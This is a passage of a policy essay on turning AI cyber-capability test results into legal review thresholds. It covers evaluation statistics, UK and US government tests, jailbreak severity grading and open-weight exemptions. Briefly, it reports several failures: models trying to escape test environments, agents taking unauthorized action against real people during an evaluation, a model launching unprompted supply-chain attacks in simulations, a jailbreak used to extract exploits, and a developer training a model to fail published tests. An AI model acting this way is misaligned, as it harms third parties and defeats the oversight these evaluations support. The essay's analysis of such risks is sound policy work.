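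Three successes in ten attempts are enough to establish a dangerous ability, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3, an attacker who tries five times has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula overstates the attacker's chances when defenders are watching, because a failed attempt may alert them and make the next one harder.

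Developers and governments score repeated attempts differently. According to Epoch, OpenAI counts one of its internal cyber ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, whereas UK AISI reports the average over single attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have about an 81% chance of passing OpenAI's test, but would average 10% on a test scored by the share of attempts that succeed. Both scoring methods are reasonable, but their results aren't comparable.

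It is much harder to draw conclusions from failure than from success. UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April, but UK AISI warned against inferring that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. In May the newer checkpoint, which had the same name, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who had cleared Mythos Preview because of the April result would have been wrong within weeks. Epoch attributes part of the public dispute over whether Mythos was overhyped to confusion between versions, since some commentators were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker one.

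A model can also fail because the tester stopped it too soon. Testers cap how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a model may use in one attempt. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI allowed 100 million and expected scores to keep rising beyond that. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on the two ranges, also found no plateau in scores.

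UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that, on its shorter tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added 4 points (an invented figure), raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, or about 4.3 doublings, would add about 17 points. Models solved around 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

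A tight token budget affects the hardest tasks most, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. UK AISI measures this effect with a time horizon like METR's, but requires the model to succeed 80% of the time rather than half. For the best current models, the horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget goes from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation unless UK AISI has added longer tasks since May, when the longest in the suite took 12 hours.

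A success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, provided that it didn't cheat, while a failure gives only a lower bound on its ability, which better elicitation or further training may raise. RAND, a policy research organization, found an example by accident. In one of its studies, people with AI assistance had almost never solved the harder puzzles. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that researchers later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a tool in which the model works largely on its own. It solved each of them in under an hour, with simple prompts and little supervision, for less than $20 altogether. The models may also have improved between the two rounds, so it's unclear how much of the change came from letting the model do the work itself.

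Testers can make a failure more informative by raising the token budget until the score stops improving. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. A plateau would be evidence of a limit, though only for that checkpoint and set of tools. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but the total is higher because reliable estimates require many tasks and several attempts at each.

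### CAISI's published evaluations

The U.S. government has published some of its own cyber testing. In December 2024, CAISI's predecessor used Cybench in its pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI, 2024). Two reports from July 2026 show how CAISI tests models, but they aren't examples of pre-deployment review because they cover Chinese models that were already available.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses two main cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench and a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off but left on the refusals trained into the models, so the scores may still slightly understate what the models can do. A government can test a closed model this way only if the developer supplies a version without the outer safeguards, so a binding rule would have to require developers to provide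 one.

CAISI gives every score a margin of error. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, give or take 1.1 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On the capture-the-flag set, GPT-5.5 led with 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. The margins on that set are nearly 3 points each, so GPT-5.5's lead there may be partly luck, but its deficit on ExploitBench isn't. The tests therefore don't all measure a single "hacking ability" equally well. Mythos Preview would be the first to cross a threshold based on exploit-building, but GPT-5.5 might well cross one based on capture-the-flag puzzles first.

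CAISI combines benchmark results statistically, using a method borrowed from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A difference of 400 points on the resulting scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points stronger. The combined score is less sensitive to the quirks of one benchmark, but it still depends on which benchmarks are included. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), restrictions on how testers could run the model left only ExploitBench for this calculation, which made the estimate less certain.

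The British and American testers' results are fairly consistent. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. A summary in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* separately put recent open models, including GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind closed ones. The two institutes cooperate closely, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The exact scores are less stable. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later, and the joint report does not explain the difference. Whether the model crossed a 23% threshold would therefore depend on which report was used.

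### Saturation

The most common complaint about cyber benchmarks is that models soon saturate them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026, quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations that were meant to stay difficult for years but that models saturated within months. For example, a government test used Cybench in December 2024, but Epoch says that Mythos Preview, announced 16 months later, essentially saturated it. CAISI now lists Cybench among its historical benchmarks.

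UK AISI's estimates suggest that the problem will continue. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost 6-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and UK AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

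These estimates are fairly rough. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and for a large part of the suite UK AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long tasks take rather than on timed attempts. Leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview changes the trend little, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the trend depends on the token budget. For models released in the past year, it is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the 2.5 million UK AISI used for its estimate.

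UK AISI keeps the smaller budget partly to stop the test from saturating. Without the cap, models succeed so often that no time horizon can be calculated. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time. Capping the budget makes sense for tracking progress from year to year, but it would be a mistake in a safety review, which should establish how much a model can do when a well-funded attacker uses it.

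Saturation is a less serious problem for a legal trigger than for research. A test that every leading model passes cannot rank them, but each pass still shows that the model has the ability. If Congress wanted to review any model that could take over a small, undefended corporate network, The Last Ones would still identify such models. By July, four publicly released closed models and the Chinese Kimi K3 had finished it, so such a trigger would cover most new frontier models. A saturated test is inadequate when the law targets a level of ability above the test's hardest task.

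### Whether the tests resemble real attacks

David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, after extra training and with help from human experts. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "useless." Slater also thinks that existing tests cover only the basics and that testers are still very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells continuous mock attacks by AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the view that static tests are inadequate, but UK AISI accepts much of the criticism.

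The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In April, UK AISI announced plans for ranges with monitoring and live incident response. As of late October, its list of publications showed no results from such a range.

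Irregular's benchmark has moved further toward real targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and exploited several previously unreported flaws, including one in the latest release of a widely used database system. This is strong evidence against the claim that tests provide no evidence about real software. That claim was easier to defend when Slater spoke in July.

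It doesn't fully answer him, because Astra failed against fully hardened targets. One of its exploits, against a common browser, worked only because Irregular had turned off a protective layer that is normally on, and a complete attack would have needed another exploit to get past it. In a separate set of tests, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51% on evading detection, the skill that matters most against an alert defender, although most of Astra's other scores had risen sharply. As of September 2026, published tests had shown that models can break into current software, but not that they can stay hidden in a guarded network while doing it.

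Realistic tests are also harder to score. A designer who plants a flaw knows how difficult it is to exploit, but Irregular has to predict the difficulty of each challenge, and its predictions don't look very accurate so far. Sol solved 14% of the challenges labeled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. If the labels were right, each model's success rate should fall at every level. Neither model showed that pattern, although neither solved any challenge in the top "Elite" group. Irregular revises its assessments after each run and advises against reading much into any one challenge. A rule that relied on a label such as "hard" would still be premature.

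The difficulty of these tests also changes over time. Vendors repair flaws, and once somebody publishes a flaw, it may end up in a later model's training data. Irregular warns that one model's result from June and another's from September are not comparable, even on the same version of the benchmark. A statutory pass mark would therefore correspond to a different level of capability every few months, and the government would have to rerun older models alongside each new one to correct for this.

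Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Slater described models trying to escape the isolated environments where his company tests them. UK AISI has since disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A law that required thorough cyber tests would also have to require secure places to run them.

### Measuring effort and cost

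Slater would like tests to measure how much effort or money an attack takes, as well as whether it succeeds. Irregular has proposed such a measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50.

The cost per successful attack is high at very small token budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular both found this pattern in their difficult tasks. The lowest point is a rough estimate of what the attack would cost a sensible attacker, which is more useful to a regulator than a success rate at an arbitrary budget.

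Cost per success can also distinguish between models that solve every task in a benchmark. If one model needed $5,000 per success and another needed $50, the second would put the attack within reach of many more people. But the measure is undefined when a model never succeeds, and it changes with the price of computing. If prices halved, every model would become twice as dangerous by this measure, even though the models hadn't changed. Irregular avoided this problem when it compared Astra and Sol by assuming the same price per token for both. A rule could do the same, but the resulting figure could differ from what attackers actually pay.

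### Offense and defense

A high score doesn't show whether a model will do more for attackers or for defenders, because both look for the same flaws. Only one of the benchmarks Epoch collected deals explicitly with defense. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre tested defensive use by having teams from nine public bodies scan their published code with frontier models for a month. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some of the weaknesses could have let an outsider run code on government systems. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

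The same search would have cost a hostile group just as little. So a cyber test can identify a powerful model, but it can't show whether delaying that model's release would reduce harm. That depends on who gets access first and how quickly defenders can repair what they find. This gives some support to the June order, under which the government and selected defenders get early access to a model that reaches the threshold. It counts somewhat against pre-approval, because a refusal would keep the model from defenders as well as attackers.

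The British exercise raises another difficulty for reviewing models one at a time. Its organizers concluded that how teams used a model mattered more than which model they chose, and that with a well-designed process many models near the frontier did comparably well at scanning code. One of these models might fall below a threshold when tested alone but do as well in practice as a model the review covers. The choice of model seems to matter a good deal more for building exploits than for scanning, however, and Epoch found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 at building them.

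### How much of the obstacle remains

The objection that AI capabilities are hard to measure no longer holds against a law that requires review once a model has demonstrated a hacking ability. Testers can define the goal in advance, check the result automatically and read the transcript for cheating. If a model took over a test network in 3 of 10 attempts, its developer could dispute how realistic the network was, but could not very plausibly call the result arbitrary.

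The objection still largely applies to a law that would treat a low score as proof of safety, unless testers can show that more computing power and better tools would not change the result. Officials may rely on a low score, as people do on other imperfect inspections, but they should set an expiry date for it and repeat the test when the model changes.

The public evidence supports the claim that a good cyber test is possible, but it does not show whether the NSA has one. The June order only commissioned a benchmark. Because the result is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether it consists of puzzles, known flaws, real systems or cyber ranges, or how large a computing budget it allows.

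Success in measuring cyber capabilities also doesn't carry over to biology. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated machine and see at once whether it works, but nobody can safely check a recipe for a pathogen that way. The sensitive biology questions in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct. In the laboratory trial with novices, people also had to turn the model's advice into physical work, whereas in cyber tests the model carries out the attack itself.

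Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, raises the further question of whether a model would attack without being told to. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, UK AISI explicitly directed the model to attack, so the result measures only what the model can do when told to. A model that is worse at hacking could still attack unprompted more often than a better one. UK AISI studies this tendency separately, and in September it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

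## Turning test results into a legal threshold

A statute that relies on a cyber test has to specify what follows from the score. Its drafter must decide which models take the test, what result meets the threshold, how many attempts that result is based on, whether safeguards stay on during testing, and when a changed model must be retested. Executive Order 14409 left these choices to agencies that have kept their decisions secret, so most public examples come from bills in Congress and industry.

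### Which models have to take the test

A mandatory scheme needs a trigger that determines whether a company must submit a model, and the company should be able to apply it before anyone runs the full test. A voluntary scheme can do without such a trigger because it can wait for developers to come forward.

The usual trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A company that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model and 0.2 × 10^26 to fine-tune it would cross the threshold. Developers can calculate compute in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If they learn to produce the same hacking ability with a tenth of the compute, the trigger will miss dangerous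 models.

Under the bill, a Commerce Department official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill with the same compute threshold. Under that bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Only Congress could lower the threshold under either bill.

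Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy group, would base the threshold on a company's finances instead. Its proposal would apply to firms that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June also has a revenue threshold. Financial triggers spare small firms, but they are only weakly tied to what any particular model can do. The FRONTIER Act reserves its licensed outside assessments for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would be exempt from them, however capable its model was.

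A statute could also require a company to notify the government when a model reaches a stated score in the company's own tests. This is the most direct trigger, and developers run hacking tests anyway. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could get a genuine but low score by testing the model with little computing power and few tools. The law would have to specify how much computing power and which tools to use, and officials would need to repeat some of the tests. A sensible design might combine the triggers, so that a compute threshold determines who must run the in-house test and the result determines who gets a government review.

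### An absolute or a relative cut-off

The administration's framework reportedly uses a relative standard. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that it covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, a phrase that developers and the White House could interpret differently. His sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic similarly promises the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security.

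The case for a relative standard is that if attackers can already use a model that breaks into a certain kind of network, another model with the same ability adds little risk. But such a standard can miss steady progress. Suppose the law covers a model only if it scores at least 5 points above the best one on the market. If companies release ten models in a row, each scoring 4 points above the last, none of them needs review, although the tenth scores 40 points above the best model available before the first release.

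An absolute cut-off, such as taking over a specified test network in half of all attempts, avoids this problem and is easier to plan for. But nearly every new model would soon exceed it, and reviewers would spend much of their time on models that give attackers nothing new. A drafter could keep the absolute cut-off and let the agency exempt a model that is no better than one already widely available. That exemption would need limits, because otherwise one careless release would make every rival model at the same level exempt.

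### How many runs a threshold needs

Suppose legislators want to cover any model that would finish a cyber range at least half the time in the long run, so the law covers models that finish it in at least 5 of 10 test runs. Ten runs give only an estimate of a model's true success rate. If that rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*.

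Adding up the chances of 5 to 10 successes shows that a model with a true rate of 40%, which the law doesn't mean to cover, still reaches the cut-off about 37% of the time. A model with a true rate of 60%, which the law does mean to cover, falls short about 17% of the time. Moving the cut-off makes one error rarer and the other more common, while adding runs reduces both:

| Runs | Successes needed | Chance of flagging a 40% model | Chance of missing a 60% model |
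|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 83% | 1% |
| 10 | 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 6 | 17% | 37% |
| 100 | 50 | 3% | 2% |

A hundred runs would probably cost little compared with a month's delay to a major product. Testers could also stop early when the result is clear, for instance if no more than one of the first ten runs succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 5% would meet that condition 91% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would meet it only about 0.2% of the time. Extra runs do little to help classify a model whose true rate is right at the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would reach the cut-off 62% of the time in ten runs and 54% of the time in a hundred.

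A relative cut-off also requires comparing two models, and ten runs of each are too few for that. In the British tests, one version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a range in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals, which show the true rates reasonably consistent with each result, are 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the later one. By Fisher's exact test, if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time.

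The later version may well be better, but these runs don't establish that. If the earlier version had succeeded in 30 of 100 runs and the later one in 60 of 100, the intervals would have been 21–40% and 50–70%, and the difference would have been clear.

Wrongly flagging a model takes up reviewers' time, and for some weeks the developer loses sales and defenders can't use the model. Missing a dangerous model can harm people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an attacker takes over.

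The number of false alarms a law should tolerate therefore depends on what happens when a model is flagged. If a flag only gives officials access to the model for a few weeks, a cut-off of 3 in 10 is defensible, even though it would flag the 40% model 83% of the time. If a flag blocks the release until officials agree, a developer could fairly demand a hundred test runs.

A drafter must also account for resubmission. The 60% model passes unflagged about 17% of the time, so a developer that submitted three slightly altered versions would have about a 42% chance of getting at least one through. Officials could prevent this by pooling the results of near-identical versions.

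### Safeguards, and why capability differs from risk

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. With safeguards off, both would get the same score on a hacking test, but releasing Mythos 5 to the public would be riskier than releasing Fable 5.

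When safeguards are on, a low test score may reveal little about the model itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A statute could therefore require tests with safeguards off to decide whether a model needs review, and tests with safeguards on to decide how the developer may release it.

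The test with safeguards on can't simply check whether a jailbreak exists, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. The company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a standard measure of how severe a jailbreak is. In Anthropic's early draft, grades run from 0 to 4, and each is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four aspects of a jailbreak:

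- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest grade and the scoring stops. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional grade, which they may raise but not lower.

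Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had gotten a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Risk can change while the model stays the same, because it depends on safeguards, attackers' other tools and what defenders have repaired.

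The government's dispute with Anthropic in June was partly about this difference. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models, found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score very low on capability gain under the draft scale. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes this case look minor, but it is still reasonable to compare a jailbroken model with other available tools.

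The scale would need more work before a law could use it. It grades a single jailbreak, but a reviewer has to judge a whole model, and the severity of the worst known jailbreak depends partly on how hard people have looked. Because the scale adds up separate scores, a very dangerous jailbreak could also get a moderate grade if it is hard to discover. Assessors can correct for this by raising the grade, but developers facing legal penalties would want to know when officials may do so. A statute could specify a search effort, such as 200 hours of expert work, and allow a general release if nobody found a jailbreak above a certain grade.

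Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's fix blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### When the model or the technology changes

A test result applies to one version of a model. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples are adding a feature, enabling a new kind of fine-tuning and releasing the model's weights. Further training could greatly improve a model's hacking ability, but it might not count as a substantial modification if the developer deployed the updated model in the same way. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria and might be able to close this gap.

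Developers update models too often for a full review each time to be realistic. Officials could instead rerun an automated test after each update and start a full review only if the score clearly rose. But with 100 runs per version and a success rate near 50%, an unchanged model would score at least 5 points higher the second time in about a quarter of cases, so a 5-point threshold would often trigger a full review by chance.

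The threshold also needs updating. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" completing its process. That is a serious objection to writing a score into a statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the compute and financial thresholds at least every two years, and changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If a cyber threshold were reviewed every two years, and the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as British estimates suggest, that length would grow about 34-fold between reviews.

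The objection is weaker if a statute specifies who sets the threshold, on what evidence and how often, but lets an agency choose the number. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to "maintain" the benchmarking process but sets no schedule for revising the threshold.

### Who should run the tests

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private verifiers that had shown they were independent of the AI industry. Applicants would have to explain how their methods would keep up with the technology, and verifiers whose methods became obsolete would lose their licenses. The Great American AI Act, another federal draft, would require a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

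Without a legal requirement, outside evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would require NSA reviews, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

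But government testers can make mistakes too. Mingyan Liu's October proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centers assess the models. This would add an outside check on the NSA, which both sets the standard and applies it under the order. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services. She concedes that the extra step would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already have defense contracts and technical staff.

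The centers would be less independent of the government than of developers, because they rely for work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A center might hesitate to contradict its sponsor repeatedly. Requiring it to send its assessments to Congress as well would make them harder to ignore.

### A secret or a public threshold

Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the administration had shown its framework to a few companies but not to the public, according to UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*.

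It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them could reveal the government's methods. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with the federal testing center, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models also overfit to widely distributed tests. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping the same skills on other tasks.

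A secret threshold makes it hard for developers to plan a release and for outsiders to find errors in the threshold. Courts may also object if the government penalizes companies under a standard those companies cannot read.

The government could keep the test tasks secret and publish the rest of the rule, including the ability being measured, the computing budget, the number of runs and the cut-off. NIST already has a program that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher who supports the administration's voluntary approach, suggests in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) that the government publish the categories of capability that concern it but not the details of the benchmark. A developer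 that knew the cut-off might weaken its model's hacking ability to stay below it, which would serve the law's purpose if the model really became weaker.

### Open-weight models

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times says the exemption includes Chinese models. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

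Oktenli defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner. He argues that reviewers of a closed model know what they are testing because the developer controls the model, its safeguards and its hosting. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can create thousands of variants, so a test of the original may soon be out of date but still give people a false sense of government approval. He also argues that mandatory testing would burden small American developers and help China. He adds that open weights let researchers inspect models and let operators of critical infrastructure run them without sending sensitive data to a vendor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that open models help AI security.

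Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory review of both open and closed models. The best argument for including open models is that nobody can recall them. A developer that discovers a problem with a closed model can add a filter or withdraw access, but review of an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before release. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so its test score without them is a close estimate of the real risk.

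Oktenli is right that later variants make a low score less reassuring, but a high score would still be informative. If the original model can take over a network, anyone who downloads it gets that ability. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which is nearly the opposite of the administration's approach.

Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best American closed ones, so the exemption may matter less for now. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had finished the British cyber range by July. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that exempt open models could come under review later if their capabilities jump. Officials who noticed the jump only after release could warn defenders but could not recall the model.

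The exemption for open models makes the most sense for foreign ones, because the United States has little power to make a Chinese company submit a model before releasing it in China. It is harder to justify for American models. A compute trigger would already exclude most small developers, so concern about their costs is a weak reason to exempt every open model.

### Review time and staffing

The order's 30-day limit on access seems to be a political compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says some industry officials had wanted to cut the earlier draft's 90 days to 14.

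Thirty days is probably enough for automated cyber tests, since testers can run many attempts in parallel. Reading the transcripts, looking for jailbreaks and checking unexpected results could take much longer. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

Reviewers would also have to handle several models at once. If five developers each submitted a new model every two months, plus one substantially modified version in between, there would be 60 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, about five would be under way at any time. Even if the federal testing center spent its whole $10 million annual budget on them, it would have about $167,000 per review.

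The center has also lost two directors since April, according to the Associated Press. But the order gives the NSA the leading role, and nobody outside government knows how many people it has assigned to these reviews.

Anthropic has promised to provide technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and computing power for their tests. This help would ease the shortage, but it could make reviewers dependent on the companies they are supposed to check. Congress could instead fund the reviews through mandatory fees, as it does for new drugs.

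Staffing would matter even more if the law let developers proceed when the government missed a deadline. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would permit release if the agency didn't finish in time. A dangerous model could then be released because the agency had too few staff to finish the review.

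## What a binding rule could require, and the bills before Congress

Congress could impose duties on developers other than an NSA review with a deadline. Officials could enforce some of these duties while knowing almost nothing about a model, but others would require them to decide whether it is safe. The objection that capabilities are too hard to measure is much stronger against the second kind.

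### Seven possible duties

Ordered from the least measurement to the most, a law could require a developer to:

1. notify the government that it has trained a powerful model or plans to release one
2. give officials access to the model before release
3. wait a fixed number of days before releasing it
4. undergo an audit by an outside body
5. carry out the changes that a reviewer recommends
6. stop developing or offering the model if an official orders it in an emergency
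7. obtain approval before release

A rule that requires developers to notify the government, give it access to the model and wait before deployment hardly depends on measuring capability. The law needs a trigger, such as an amount of training compute. Once a model meets that trigger, a court only has to check whether the developer sent the notice, provided the model and waited.

How much measurement an audit needs depends on what the auditor has to find out. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is fairly ordinary auditing. Judging whether those tests could rule out a catastrophe is much harder, and a private auditor would face the same gaps in the science as a government official would.

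Recommendations are easier to enforce when they are specific. If testers find a jailbreak that gets a model to write working exploits, they can ask the developer to block it and then retry the attack. Measuring one weakness twice is easier than measuring the model's overall safety. A recommendation to "reduce cyber risk" would be much harder to enforce, because neither side could tell when the developer had done enough.

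An emergency stop would be less demanding than pre-approval, though either can keep a model off the market. A successful attack in a test can justify a stop, whereas approval has to rest largely on failed attacks, which are much weaker evidence. Approval would also require officials to judge every covered model, while they would need to justify a stop only for the rare model that alarmed them.

Stopping a release still requires some judgment about how likely harm is, which a hacking test doesn't measure. The duties that need little measurement also achieve less by themselves, since a notice, for example, protects people only if someone acts on it.

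Some people who accept testing worry that light requirements would grow into heavier ones. The columnist Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, warns that a safety review can drift into licensing. He wants Congress to define which models and risks the review covers, set deadlines and protect trade secrets. He quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who said reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks."

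### Early access without a veto

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for giving the government early access but no power to refuse release. Her comments appear in a news article reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group. She says many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use frontier models internally. A barrier to release would not reduce those risks, and it would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that the public and independent experts cannot examine.

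Toner thinks CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, should have had early access to Claude Mythos Preview to coordinate the defense of critical infrastructure. Early access can help with this even without a precise measure of the model's capabilities. If a model finds a flaw in software that power companies use, CISA can help them repair it.

Her argument is strongest for hacking, where a few weeks' notice lets defenders fix vulnerabilities. It is weaker for biology, because a health agency could do much less in a month to prepare for a new pathogen. It also assumes that the government has the staff to use the access. Representative Josh Gottheimer has urged Congress to make sure CISA has enough staff, and MeriTalk reports that a Senate spending proposal from November includes more than $60 million for hiring at the agency.

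Some opponents of pre-approval accept much of this. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former Federal Trade Commission technologist, told the same publication that approval would create a false sense of security. But he supported CAISI's voluntary evaluations because the government may know things about adversaries and its own systems that companies don't. So Chilson and Toner agree that early access is useful. The argument for making it compulsory is that developers can refuse to take part in a voluntary system.

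### Merger notification and drug approval

Merger law shows how a government can make companies wait without approving what they do. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. If either agency has concerns, it can request more documents, which normally extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. If the agencies then do nothing, the companies may merge. An agency that wants to prevent the merger has to persuade a federal judge that the merger would probably harm competition.

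Merger review also involves disputed measurements. Economists on opposite sides of a case often disagree about the size of the relevant market, which can determine whether the merger looks harmful. The process still works because most mergers go ahead after the waiting period, and only the contested ones depend on those estimates.

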